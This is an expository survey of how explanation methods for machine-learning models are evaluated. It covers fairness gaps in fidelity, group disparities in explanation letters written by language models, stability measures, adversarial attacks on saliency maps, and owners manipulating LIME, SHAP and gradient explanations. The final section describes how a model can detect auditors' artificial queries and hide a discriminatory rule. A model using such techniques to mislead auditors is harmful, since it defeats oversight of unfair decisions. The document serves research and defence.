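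The control rules out biased training text, but it can't separate gender from the answer, because GECO asks the network to predict gender. Suppose a network answers "male" unless it finds a female word. Deleting "she" would then change its answer, but deleting "he" would not. An explanation that correctly names the gendered word would score well on comprehensiveness for female sentences and badly for male ones. The same would happen if a network used a similar shortcut to tell sentences about cats from sentences about dogs, and perfectly balanced data don't stop a network from learning this shortcut. Consistent with this, Dhaini and colleagues found that, for a given model, the different explanation methods usually favoured the same gender on the faithfulness measures. They interpret this as a sign that the model largely determines which gender is favoured.

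The defendants' records are a better test, because men and women appear with both outcomes. In these records, 63% of runs had significant differences on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but fewer than 40% did on the soft-masking versions. Neither figure is a clean measure of faithfulness, because deleting words creates strange inputs and Huang and Chan found that soft masking favours high attributions. Dhaini and colleagues also compared all the men with all the women, so differences in their criminal records could explain some of the gap. Comparing men and women who received the same prediction would remove one source of confounding.

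### Tracing a gap to the data

Groups in real data differ in many ways, and nobody knows which difference causes a gap in explanation quality. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore simulates 20,000 people with a group, two other features and a yes-or-no outcome, and changes one property of the data at a time. It uses LIME to explain a logistic regression and a neural network, and measures the accuracy gap between groups.

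The size of the disadvantaged group hardly affected the gap. Among models that did not use group membership, the gap stayed near 0.2 points whether that group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Among models that did use it, the gap never exceeded 1.6 points.

Leaving some kinds of people out of the training data had a larger effect. The researchers removed members of the disadvantaged group who had low values of one feature, until the group's remaining values covered only a fifth of the range in the test data. The gap for a neural network that used group membership rose from 0.18 to 4.46 points. A lender that wants better explanations for a small group may therefore gain more from adding records of people it has overlooked than from adding more records like those it already has.

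Leaving out a feature that affects the outcome also widened the neural network's gap, from 0.09 to 1.55 points when that effect was strong. The gap was largest when a feature related to the outcome differently in each group, as when a career break predicts missed payments for men but not for women. As this difference grew from moderate to high, the gap rose from 3.7 to 27.6 points for a neural network without access to group membership, and from 1.5 to 5.9 points for one with access.

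Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that excluding group membership hides its importance. Judging by the simulation's design, a more specific reason may be that the other two features together largely reveal a person's group, but a network can infer it only by learning a sharp bend that LIME's straight line cannot fit. If that is right, removing sex or race from a model can make explanations less equal without stopping the model from using that information.

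For the logistic regressions, the gap stayed below 0.6 points even when the groups differed most. A linear surrogate can imitate a linear model well for both groups even if the model predicts badly for one of them, so the small gap is a good result for the explanations but doesn't show that the model predicts equally well for both groups.

The simulations don't predict what will happen in a particular dataset. On the income data, the largest gap from average fell slightly, from 2.5 to 2.2 points, when gender was left out of the neural network, which is the opposite of the simulated result. The gap also fell when nationality was left out. The study covers only LIME, and the causes of gaps in SHAP could differ.

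### When a language model puts the explanation into words

A list of SHAP values means little to most loan applicants, so some developers ask a language model to turn the list into a letter. This adds another step at which groups can receive different treatment. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) isolated this step in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They trained models on data about credit, employment, school performance and law school admission, leaving out protected attributes such as sex, race or age. They then selected 100 people with unfavourable decisions from each dataset and had five language models explain the three features with the largest SHAP values.

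Each language model wrote about each person with the protected attributes shown, with them withheld, and with one of them swapped for another value. This allows five comparisons:

| Texts compared | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|
| Two groups, attributes shown | The groups receive different texts, for whatever reason |
| Two groups, attributes withheld | The groups' other data cause a difference |
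| The same people, attributes shown or withheld | Disclosing the attributes changes the text |
| The same people, true or swapped attribute | The attribute's value changes the text |
| Members of different groups with the same label | The groups' other data cause a difference even when the label is the same |

Another language model extracted the features, values and directions that each text mentioned, and the researchers compared them with the SHAP results. In a manual check of 100 texts, the model had extracted everything correctly from 94. The researchers also measured tone by counting positive and negative words. Faithfulness here means agreement with the SHAP values, so a letter could pass even if SHAP was the wrong method for the applicant's question.

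The less faithful models often wrote plausible statements that contradicted the SHAP values. In the employment model, one to five years' experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently by treating longer experience as better. More women than men had this much experience (53% against 26%), so GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction of the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The same error affected younger employees. Changing their stated age group hardly altered the error rate, which shows that the difference came from their work histories rather than the age label.

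Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 such disparities in faithfulness, none of them in the two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. These models gave the correct direction for 98.6% and 94.4% of features, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. Because they made so few mistakes, there was little room for a disparity, so the result does not show that their mistakes are spread evenly across groups.

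Using more faithful models did not remove differences in what the texts covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 17 of the 34 disparities of this kind. When given the race of law school applicants, it added a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision to 38% of letters to non-white applicants and 12% of letters to white ones. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the share of their letters with this statement to 10%. The statement was true, but it left less room for explanation because letters were limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28% when the model was not given their race.

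The sex label also affected tone. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about their schoolwork, and relabelling girls as boys made the letters to them only as positive as those to boys. The difference disappeared when the model was not given the pupils' sex.

Withholding the attributes removed most of the differences in coverage and tone but not those in faithfulness, some of which it made worse. Without the attributes, GPT-4o mini invented more feature values for employees, and the accuracy of the values it gave for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. Only the two most faithful models had no significant disparities between groups, and only when the attributes were withheld. Even they could still have substantial disparities that the tests missed. With 50 people in each group, if the letters mention a feature for 5 people in one group, they must mention it for at least 13 in the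 other for the difference to be significant. Correcting for multiple tests means the difference must be even larger.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) takes a simpler approach, giving five language models 80 scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario stated the decision and came in two versions that differed only in a demographic detail, usually signalled by a name. The models' explanations for the two versions differed in length by 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5. Differences were highly significant on all eight measures of length, tone, hedging and vocabulary.

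That significant result is weak evidence of a difference between groups, because Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference in explanation length was above zero. Two different texts almost always differ a little in length, so two names from the same group would probably also have produced a significant result, and such pairs would make a good control. The signed differences that Veldanda also reports are more useful because random differences cancel out, leaving any consistent disadvantage.

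Instructions to ignore personal characteristics, or to write equally detailed explanations for everyone, had no significant effect on the differences in style. Veldanda suggests that training has built these inequalities into the models. The instructions would also be expected to fail if much of the variation were random, because an instruction about fairness would not be expected to reduce random variation.

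### Small groups and many tests

Balagopalan and colleagues' measure has the same problem, because it is the absolute difference between groups, which can never be negative. They used a one-sided Wilcoxon test on five runs to check whether each gap was above zero. If every run has a gap, however tiny, the test gives p = 1/32, or about 0.03. A significant result therefore shows only that the groups' scores were not exactly equal in any run.

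When a group is small, a gap can appear by chance. If the true fidelity is 90% for everyone, and an evaluator tests 900 people in one group and 20 in another, the measured gap will still average about 5 points in either direction. In the earlier example, with 95% fidelity for 900 people and 75% for 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 11 to 29 points, so the gap is clearly real but its size is uncertain.

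A permutation test handles both problems. The evaluator shuffles the group labels among the people, recomputes the gap, and repeats this a thousand times. Chance is a plausible explanation if 200 of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one, but not if only two are. The evaluator should shuffle labels across people rather than across runs, because repeated runs on the same dataset reuse the same people and don't show whether the gap would hold for others.

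Testing many measures, methods and groups creates false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, Dai and colleagues' 162 comparisons would produce up to about eight significant results by chance. They found about 30, so chance is unlikely to account for all of them, though the comparisons overlap too much for an exact calculation. It is harder to tell which ones are real. Each comparison used five random splits of the data, and with five values on each side, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. None of the individual results would survive a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 162 comparisons, a standard way to limit the expected share of false discoveries. Five splits are too few for that many comparisons. Van den Bulck and colleagues applied this correction separately within small batches of related tests, which is less strict than correcting across the whole study.

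In very large samples, even trivial differences between groups become statistically significant. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap would matter to the people affected, and report the size of every gap with its confidence interval.

### People who belong to several groups

Equal fidelity for men and women, and for younger and older people, does not guarantee equal fidelity for older women. Suppose these four groups are the same size:

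| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Women | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Both sexes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Younger men and older women are 20 points behind older men and younger women, even though there is no gap by sex alone or by age alone. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combined groups because their samples were too small, and Van den Bulck and colleagues compared only two groups at a time.

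Combining two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands gives 30 groups and 435 pairs to compare. A test set of 2,000 people would have an average of 67 in each group, and far fewer in some. An evaluator can choose a few combinations in advance, such as groups that have faced discrimination in lending, and collect enough cases to test them well. For the rest, reporting wide confidence intervals is more honest than reporting no significant difference.

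### Whether equal quality is the right aim

Some differences between explanations are harmless. For example, language models were more likely to mention a law school applicant's grades when the grades were above average, and women more often had above-average grades. Van den Bulck and colleagues argue that differences caused by people's own records can be legitimate, while those caused only by a group label generally are not. This distinction is useful but not enough to decide whether a difference is fair, because the errors about work experience also came from people's records and left women with false explanations.

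Sparsity raises a similar difficulty. If a model uses more features to make predictions for one group, that group's explanations will be longer and harder to read. Dai and colleagues warn that forcing both groups' explanations to the same length could make them less faithful. The longer explanation may be accurate, and the evaluator should ask why the model uses more features for that group.

A gap can also close because some explanations get worse. The table compares three methods for the lender's two groups.

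| Method | Fidelity for the 900 | Fidelity for the 100 | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| B | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| C | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

B has the smallest gap, but compared with A, it gives 180 more people an explanation that doesn't match their decision, and helps nobody. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that when equality conflicts with overall quality, it may be better to choose the method with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group. Here that method is C, a sensible choice because it helps ten people in the smaller group while disadvantaging 45 in the larger one, and serves neither group badly.

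The rule can also lead to large losses in one group for a small gain in another. A method with fidelities of 77% and 76% would rank above A, although it would worsen 162 explanations in the larger group to improve one in the smaller. An evaluator can limit such trades by setting a minimum fidelity for every group and choosing the method with the best average among those that meet it. If no method meets the minimum for the smaller group, the lender needs a different way to explain those decisions, or a model simple enough to explain directly.

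## Testing explanations against small changes to the input

Even within one group, two nearly identical applicants can receive the same decision but very different explanations. The explanation method may be erratic, or the model may have reached the same decision in different ways, in which case both explanations can be correct. An evaluator who finds such a difference therefore has to work out whether it comes from the method or the model.

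### Measures of stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divided the change in an explanation by the change in the input. If e(x) is the explanation of x, and double bars stand for distance, then

local Lipschitz estimate at x = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

An estimate of 5 means that the explanation can change five times as much as the input. Categories, such as the type of charge against a defendant, can't change by tiny amounts, so for categorical data they compared each person only with similar people in the test set. They don't consider any particular value ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods. Even these comparisons require care, because multiplying every attribution by ten also multiplies the estimate by ten.

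Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, who also introduced the infidelity measure, do not divide by the distance:

maximum sensitivity at x = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

This stays finite when an explanation jumps between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, whereas the Lipschitz estimate grows without limit.

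Neither formula checks whether the model's output stays the same. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compare only inputs that the model puts in the same class. They add that a network can use different neurons to reach the same class, and that its explanations should then differ too. Their three measures therefore each divide the percentage change in the explanation by a different quantity.

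| Measure | What the change in the explanation is divided by | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | distance between the inputs | size of the neighbourhood |
| Maximum sensitivity | nothing | size of the neighbourhood |
| Relative input stability | percentage change in the input | size of the neighbourhood, predicted class |
| Relative representation stability | percentage change in the network's internal activations | the same |
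| Relative output stability | change in the network's raw outputs | the same |

The relative stability measures, despite their names, give higher scores to less stable explanations. No method was completely stable in tests on credit, bail and income data, which used 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 people's records per dataset. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average. Because the measures use percentage changes, a method that gives many features attributions near zero can look very unstable even if nobody would notice the difference. For example, an attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.011 has changed by 1,000%.

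All five measures describe the worst case, which evaluators can only estimate by searching. A weak search misses the worst case and makes explanations look more stable than they are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They still found that methods that sample altered inputs, especially LIME, were less stable than gradient methods. LIME's random sampling may account for some of this, so an evaluator should first run LIME twice on the same input to see how much its explanations vary.

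### When the explanation and the prediction change separately

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes the usual attack on an explanation as a small change to the input that clearly alters the explanation but barely affects the prediction. A small change can also alter the prediction while leaving the explanation the same. Stability measures don't detect this, because the relative measures exclude pairs of inputs with different predicted classes and the other two give an unchanged explanation a perfect score.

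Neither pattern proves that an explanation is wrong. If the two-feature lender's threshold is 10, applicants at (2, 3.9) and (2, 4.1) score 9.9 and 10.1 and get different decisions. Their gradients are still the same, and correctly describe how each applicant could raise their score.

For the opposite pattern, take a model whose output is the larger of two features, f = max(x₁, x₂). At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because small changes to the second feature have no effect. At (0.99, 1.00) the output is again 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Both gradients are correct. A smoothed version of the maximum gives steadier ones:

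f_T = T log(e^(x₁/T) + e^(x₂/T)), with temperature T = 0.1

| | Gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation at (1.00, 0.99) | (1, 0) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| Explanation at (0.99, 1.00) | (0, 1) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| Change in explanation divided by change in input | 100 | 5 |
| Typical error in predicting the effect of lowering one feature by 0.005 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Typical error in predicting the effect of lowering one feature by 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

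The last two rows give root-mean-square errors at the first input. The smoothed gradient is 20 times steadier, but it describes a different function, whose output at the first input is 1.06. It also gives nearly half the importance to a feature that has no effect on the real model's output for very small changes around that point. For larger changes, though, the smoothed gradient is more accurate. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 reduces the real output by only 0.01, because x₂ is then the larger feature. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.1 and the smoothed gradient a fall of about 0.05. Stability and faithfulness therefore conflict here if the explanation is supposed to describe very small changes, but not changes of about 0.1.

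Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing could improve both properties in trained networks. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They conclude that improving one property need not worsen the other. However, their infidelity tests used large changes, such as removing square patches of an image, and the example of the maximum suggests that such changes favour smoothing. The benefit was also less uniform than they state, since smoothing left the gradient's sensitivity unchanged at 1.15 on CIFAR-10.

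*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger argument that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a model behaves across a neighbourhood of inputs, but less so for someone who wants to know which feature matters at a single input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly distinguish between a developer tracing an error, who needs an exact account of what affected the output, including noise, and a scientist studying the phenomenon behind the data, who needs the part that stays stable when the input changes slightly.

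If a model outputs the larger of two features, stating that rule explains the output both stably and faithfully, because the rule is true at every input. The gradient is unstable because it gives only a slope for each feature, and those slopes switch when the other feature becomes larger. A lender with such a model could avoid the conflict between stability and faithfulness by telling applicants the rule.

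An evaluator can check whether the model causes the instability by changing each feature slightly at both inputs and comparing the results with what each explanation predicts. If both explanations predict correctly, the model itself behaves differently at the two inputs. A definition of stability quoted in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) is harder to rely on because it considers only small variations in unimportant features. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient marks x₂ as unimportant, yet raising x₂ by 0.02 reverses the explanation.

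### The first attacks on image explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for imperceptible changes to photographs that alter the explanation but not the predicted class. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, and allowed no pixel value to change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

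Random noise of this size pushed over 70% of the 1,000 most important pixels out of the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it, although the network still recognised the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

The result for random noise is less serious than it sounds. With about 50,000 pixels in each photograph, two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps. A doctor looking at the highlighted region rather than individual pixels might see no difference. The deliberate changes are more serious because they moved the highlighted region.

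They also tested explanations that name the training images with the most influence on a prediction. After deliberate changes to photographs of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one photograph of a sunflower, the images named in the explanation changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the photograph showed a sunflower.

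Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose the new explanation. They tested six explanation methods on 100 photographs each, using VGG-16, another image classifier. They altered each photograph so that its explanation resembled that of a second, randomly chosen photograph. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. A picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat, and the explanation of another picture became a written message that it had been manipulated. An attacker with this much control could hide a bad reason behind a sensible-looking one, which is worse than scrambling the explanation.

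Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient is correct both before and after the change, as it is for the maximum. In their view, the network is fragile and the gradient accurately reflects this. This defence doesn't extend to Guided Backpropagation, which Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated, because that method does not compute the network's true gradient.

### Why curvature makes gradients unstable

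Dombrowski and colleagues explain the instability using the surface formed by all the inputs that give the same output. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface. For the maximum, the inputs with an output of 1 form two straight edges that meet at a corner, (1, 1). The points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) lie on either side of the corner, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them. A ReLU network has many such corners. Sarpong and Commey describe its output as piecewise linear and its gradient as piecewise constant, which means the gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet.

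Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus rounds the corners:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

For a network of this kind, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ βC × d(p, q)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and q are nearby inputs with the same output, d is the distance between them along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β gives rounder corners and a tighter limit on how far the gradient can turn. The smoothed maximum is an example. A network can compute the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and using softplus with β = 10 instead of the ReLU gives exactly the smoothed function in the table.

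Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that images are vulnerable because they have so many pixels, and tiny changes to all of them add up. They illustrate this with a model that applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the pixels, S = g(wᵀx). As the number of pixels grows, the model's gradient can change by a larger percentage. But the gradient always points in the direction of w, so the relative importance of the pixels never changes. This accounts for instability in the gradient's size, but a map can shift to highlight a different region only if the network is more complex.

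### Vision-language, audio and time-series models

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes attacks on heatmaps for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In one example, the model still recognised a bench, but the heatmap moved from the bench to an unrelated part of the picture. Babadi and Karimipour measured the overlap between the most highlighted areas before and after the attack by dividing the shared area by the combined area. The overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on the ImageNet image collection, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k.

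These shifts are smaller than the example suggests. If the two highlighted areas are the same size, an overlap of 0.5 leaves two-thirds of each area unchanged, and the overlap on Flickr30k means that most of the map stayed where it was. The heatmaps also have a weakness that gradients lack. CLIP makes its prediction by comparing the text with one summary of the whole image, but the heatmap compares the text with a separate representation of each patch. The patch representations can therefore change while the summary hardly does, so the heatmap may not have been a faithful explanation even before the attack.

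*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) tested GradCAM and LRP on three detectors of AI-generated music. The researchers added noise to 100 recordings from a collection of real and AI-generated songs, using a model of human hearing to keep the noise inaudible. AST was the easiest detector to manipulate, with an average robustness rank of 3.0, compared with 4.2 for VGGish and 7.8 for SpecTTTra. Dense rock and electronic music hid the noise better than sparse classical or acoustic recordings.

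Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that detectors which use attention are more vulnerable than VGGish, which does not. Yet SpecTTTra, the most resistant of the three detectors, also uses attention. The ranks also combine how far the explanation maps moved with sound quality, so they don't show the movement alone. Automatic measures estimated the sound quality, and listeners might judge it differently.

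*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the prediction changes but the explanation does not. If a hospital treated a stable explanation as a sign that a heart monitor's output was sound, an attacker could pass that check by changing the output while preserving the explanation. The table shows results for TimeX++, an explanation method for time series. Alignment is how well the explanation matches a reference explanation of the original class, on a scale from 0 to 1.

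| Change to the input | Artificial data: moved to the chosen class | Artificial data: alignment | Heartbeats: moved to the chosen class | Heartbeats: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.4% | 0.79 | 9.3% | 0.64 |
| Attack on the prediction only | 84.6% | 0.26 | 94.6% | 0.64 |
| Attack on both | 84.8% | 0.85 | about 95% | 0.71 |

On the artificial data, an attack aimed only at the prediction also disrupted the explanation, so an auditor might have noticed it. On the heartbeat data, the same attack left the explanation as well aligned as random noise did, so an auditor checking explanations would have had no warning, even though the attack was not designed to preserve them.

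This is strong evidence that a stable explanation does not prove a decision is reliable. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, because the model may still rely on the same part of a heartbeat but interpret it differently. Wang and colleagues also let each value change by up to a tenth of the series' range, about three times the limit Ghorbani and colleagues set for pixels. Someone might notice changes of that size on a real monitor.

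### Smoothing and averaging explanations

Some defences change only the explanation, not the model. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the original network for predictions but compute the explanation from a copy with softplus in place of ReLU. With the softplus parameter β around 1, this largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. This method needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically averages over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target it directly, but explanations from both methods were still much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones.

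More smoothing makes explanations more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast SmoothGrad's explanations can change. The limit is lower when more noise is added and higher when the model's gradients are larger. But heavy smoothing may produce an explanation of a very different model. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with smoother units. Its explanations became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy on ten classes of photographs fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing.

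Mehrpanah and colleagues treat this as a loss of predictive performance. Users of Dombrowski and colleagues' method would avoid that loss, because the original network still makes the predictions, but their explanations would come from a network that can't do the task. Before using a smoothed copy, an evaluator should check how often its predictions match the original's, as with any surrogate.

Baniecki and Biecek describe another defence, which is to average the explanations from several methods. An attack designed for one method has less effect on the average. However, the methods may measure different things. The three attributions for the credit score, (3, 1), (3, 4) and (3, 0.5), average to about (3, 1.8), and 1.8 is neither the effect of an extra year in the job nor the contribution of time in the job against either baseline.

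### Training a steadier model

Other defences make the model itself less sharply curved. A curvature penalty adds a term to the training loss, and Mehrpanah and colleagues use one that penalises large gradients. Adversarial training adds inputs altered to cause mistakes to the training data. Implicit regularisation uses a larger learning rate, the size of each training step, instead of an extra loss term, because larger steps tend to lead to flatter solutions. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared these approaches on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

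| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Implicit regularisation | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sensitivity measures how far an attack can turn the gradient's direction, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The ResNet-50's scores of 0.61 and 0.10 correspond to turns of roughly 36 and 6 degrees. The transformer's explanations were already fairly stable, so they had less room to improve. The curvature penalty made training about four times slower, while implicit regularisation added almost no training time.

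Implicit regularisation therefore looks like the best choice, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. It differs from ordinary training mainly in the learning rate, and it raised accuracy by 6 points, which suggests that the ordinary networks' learning rate was too low. A developer who had already tuned the learning rate for accuracy might see little further improvement. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on small datasets, so the results may not hold for large pretrained models.

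The gains also often don't extend to explanations based on attention weights. Ordinary attention divides a fixed total among the parts of an input, and a larger learning rate lets it concentrate on fewer of them. Concentrated attention can shift further than evenly spread attention, so the explanation may become less stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the gains by removing the fixed total, but a developer who does this can't reuse the weights of an existing model.

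A model that is less sensitive to small input changes does not necessarily have more faithful explanations. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that smoothing and robust training can both reduce sensitivity without preserving faithfulness. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explanation map can stay the same under attack and still highlight a misleading region. Its training method therefore also encourages maps to match regions that people find meaningful. The paper reports a 37% gain in accuracy under attack, with 16% more training time.

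However, training for plausibility in this way may improve how the maps look more than how faithful they are. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training networks with objectives for their explanations had no clear overall effect on fidelity, which rose less reliably than plausibility. An evaluator should therefore repeat the faithfulness tests on the retrained model.

Retraining also creates a new model to explain. A lender that adopts a steadier model can explain its future decisions more consistently, but applicants refused under the old model still need explanations of that model, however unstable those explanations are.

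## Testing explanations when the model's owner may mislead

Every test so far assumes that the evaluator is examining the model that makes the decisions, and that nobody set out to make its explanations misleading. A lender facing a discrimination claim has reasons to present a different model or to distort the explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, the party that supplies the explanation controls the model, the explainer's settings or both, and gains if a bad decision rule looks harmless. A refused applicant could use an accurate explanation in court, so the lender would rather supply one that nobody can contest.

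An evaluator in an adversarial setting needs to find out:

- who chose the explanation method, its settings and its reference data, and whether they had already seen the resulting explanations
- who can query the deployed model, how often, and with which inputs
- whether the owner can tell an auditor's queries from ordinary applications
- whether the model that answers the auditor also makes the decisions

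### Why LIME and SHAP are exposed

LIME and SHAP calculate attributions partly from the model's outputs for people who do not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the job. These off-distribution inputs can accidentally distort a removal test. An owner can also exploit them deliberately, because changing the model's outputs for these inputs can change the attributions without affecting decisions about real applicants.

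Suppose a lender's model deducts two points from applicants of one nationality, but only when the application looks real. If only 5% of LIME's altered copies look real, regardless of nationality, the average effect of nationality across the copies is 5% of two points. LIME's coefficient for nationality will then be about −0.1 instead of −2.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) tested how far a model's owner could mislead these two explanation methods. They used data on 6,172 US defendants, 1,994 US communities and their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset, they began with a model that used only a sensitive feature, race for the first two and gender for the third. They then altered the model so that it relied on one or two harmless features instead when an input looked artificial. The table shows how often the explanation no longer ranked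 the sensitive feature first.

| Data | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Decisions unchanged in the models built to mislead SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The models built to mislead LIME made the same decision as the original model in every held-out case. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the coefficient for a harmless feature went from 0 to 0.42.

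SHAP was harder to fool because its values must add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. When the harmless rule depended on two features jointly, neither accounted for that difference alone. SHAP then divided the attribution among several features, and the sensitive one still ranked first more often.

The last column weakens the SHAP results further. In the communities data, 25% of decisions changed. If the harmless rule agreed with the race rule half the time, as it would by chance, the altered model must have applied the harmless rule to about half of the real communities, and for those an explanation that leaves out race is correct.

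Changing the explainer's settings did little to expose the altered models. Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood and its distance measure, and gave SHAP 5 or 15 typical records for reference instead of 10, but none of these changes had an effect. Using a record of zeros as SHAP's reference made the deception more effective. Switching to a different explanation method helped more, because models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, although models built to mislead SHAP sometimes misled LIME as well.

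### Explaining with realistic inputs

The most direct defence is to stop using unrealistic inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe several ways to do this. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues draw SHAP's replacement values from people similar to the applicant. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja generate realistic records for both LIME and SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer score how unusual each altered record is and discard the strangest. In an example from the communities data, discarding these records largely restored the original explanation, with the percentage of white residents as the most influential feature.

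Shrotri and colleagues let users restrict which altered inputs LIME creates, and compare the restricted explanation with the ordinary one. A sharp difference is a warning that the model behaves differently on strange inputs. An auditor can run this comparison without knowing how the owner altered the model.

The survey lists all these defences against the attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. An owner who knows how an auditor generates records could try to recognise those records too, so a defence's success against that attack is weak evidence that it would work against a new one.

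Realistic inputs also change what SHAP measures. The postcode figure exactly tracks an applicant's income, so if SHAP fills in unknown features only with values that fit the known ones, learning either figure reveals the other. SHAP then splits income's 3 points equally between the two, giving 1.5 to the postcode figure even though the model never uses it. An auditor looking for proxies for race may welcome this, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know what the lender scored.

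### Gradient explanations and redundant features

Gradient explanations don't require imaginary applicants, but they can still describe changes to the input that never happen. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained image classifiers to change their explanations. In some cases, the explanation then highlighted a different part of the image as most important, though the classifier lost very little accuracy. Heo and colleagues raise the objection that retraining may also have changed how the model classifies images, in which case the new explanation could be right.

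*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows how a model's owner can change its gradient-based explanations without changing its decisions. In one example, a lender's score gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The lender adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 40% of income. A second model then makes exactly the same decisions, but in its explanations the two financial features far outweigh gender. The gradient is mathematically correct, but it describes what would happen if income rose while tax stayed the same, which is impossible for any applicant.

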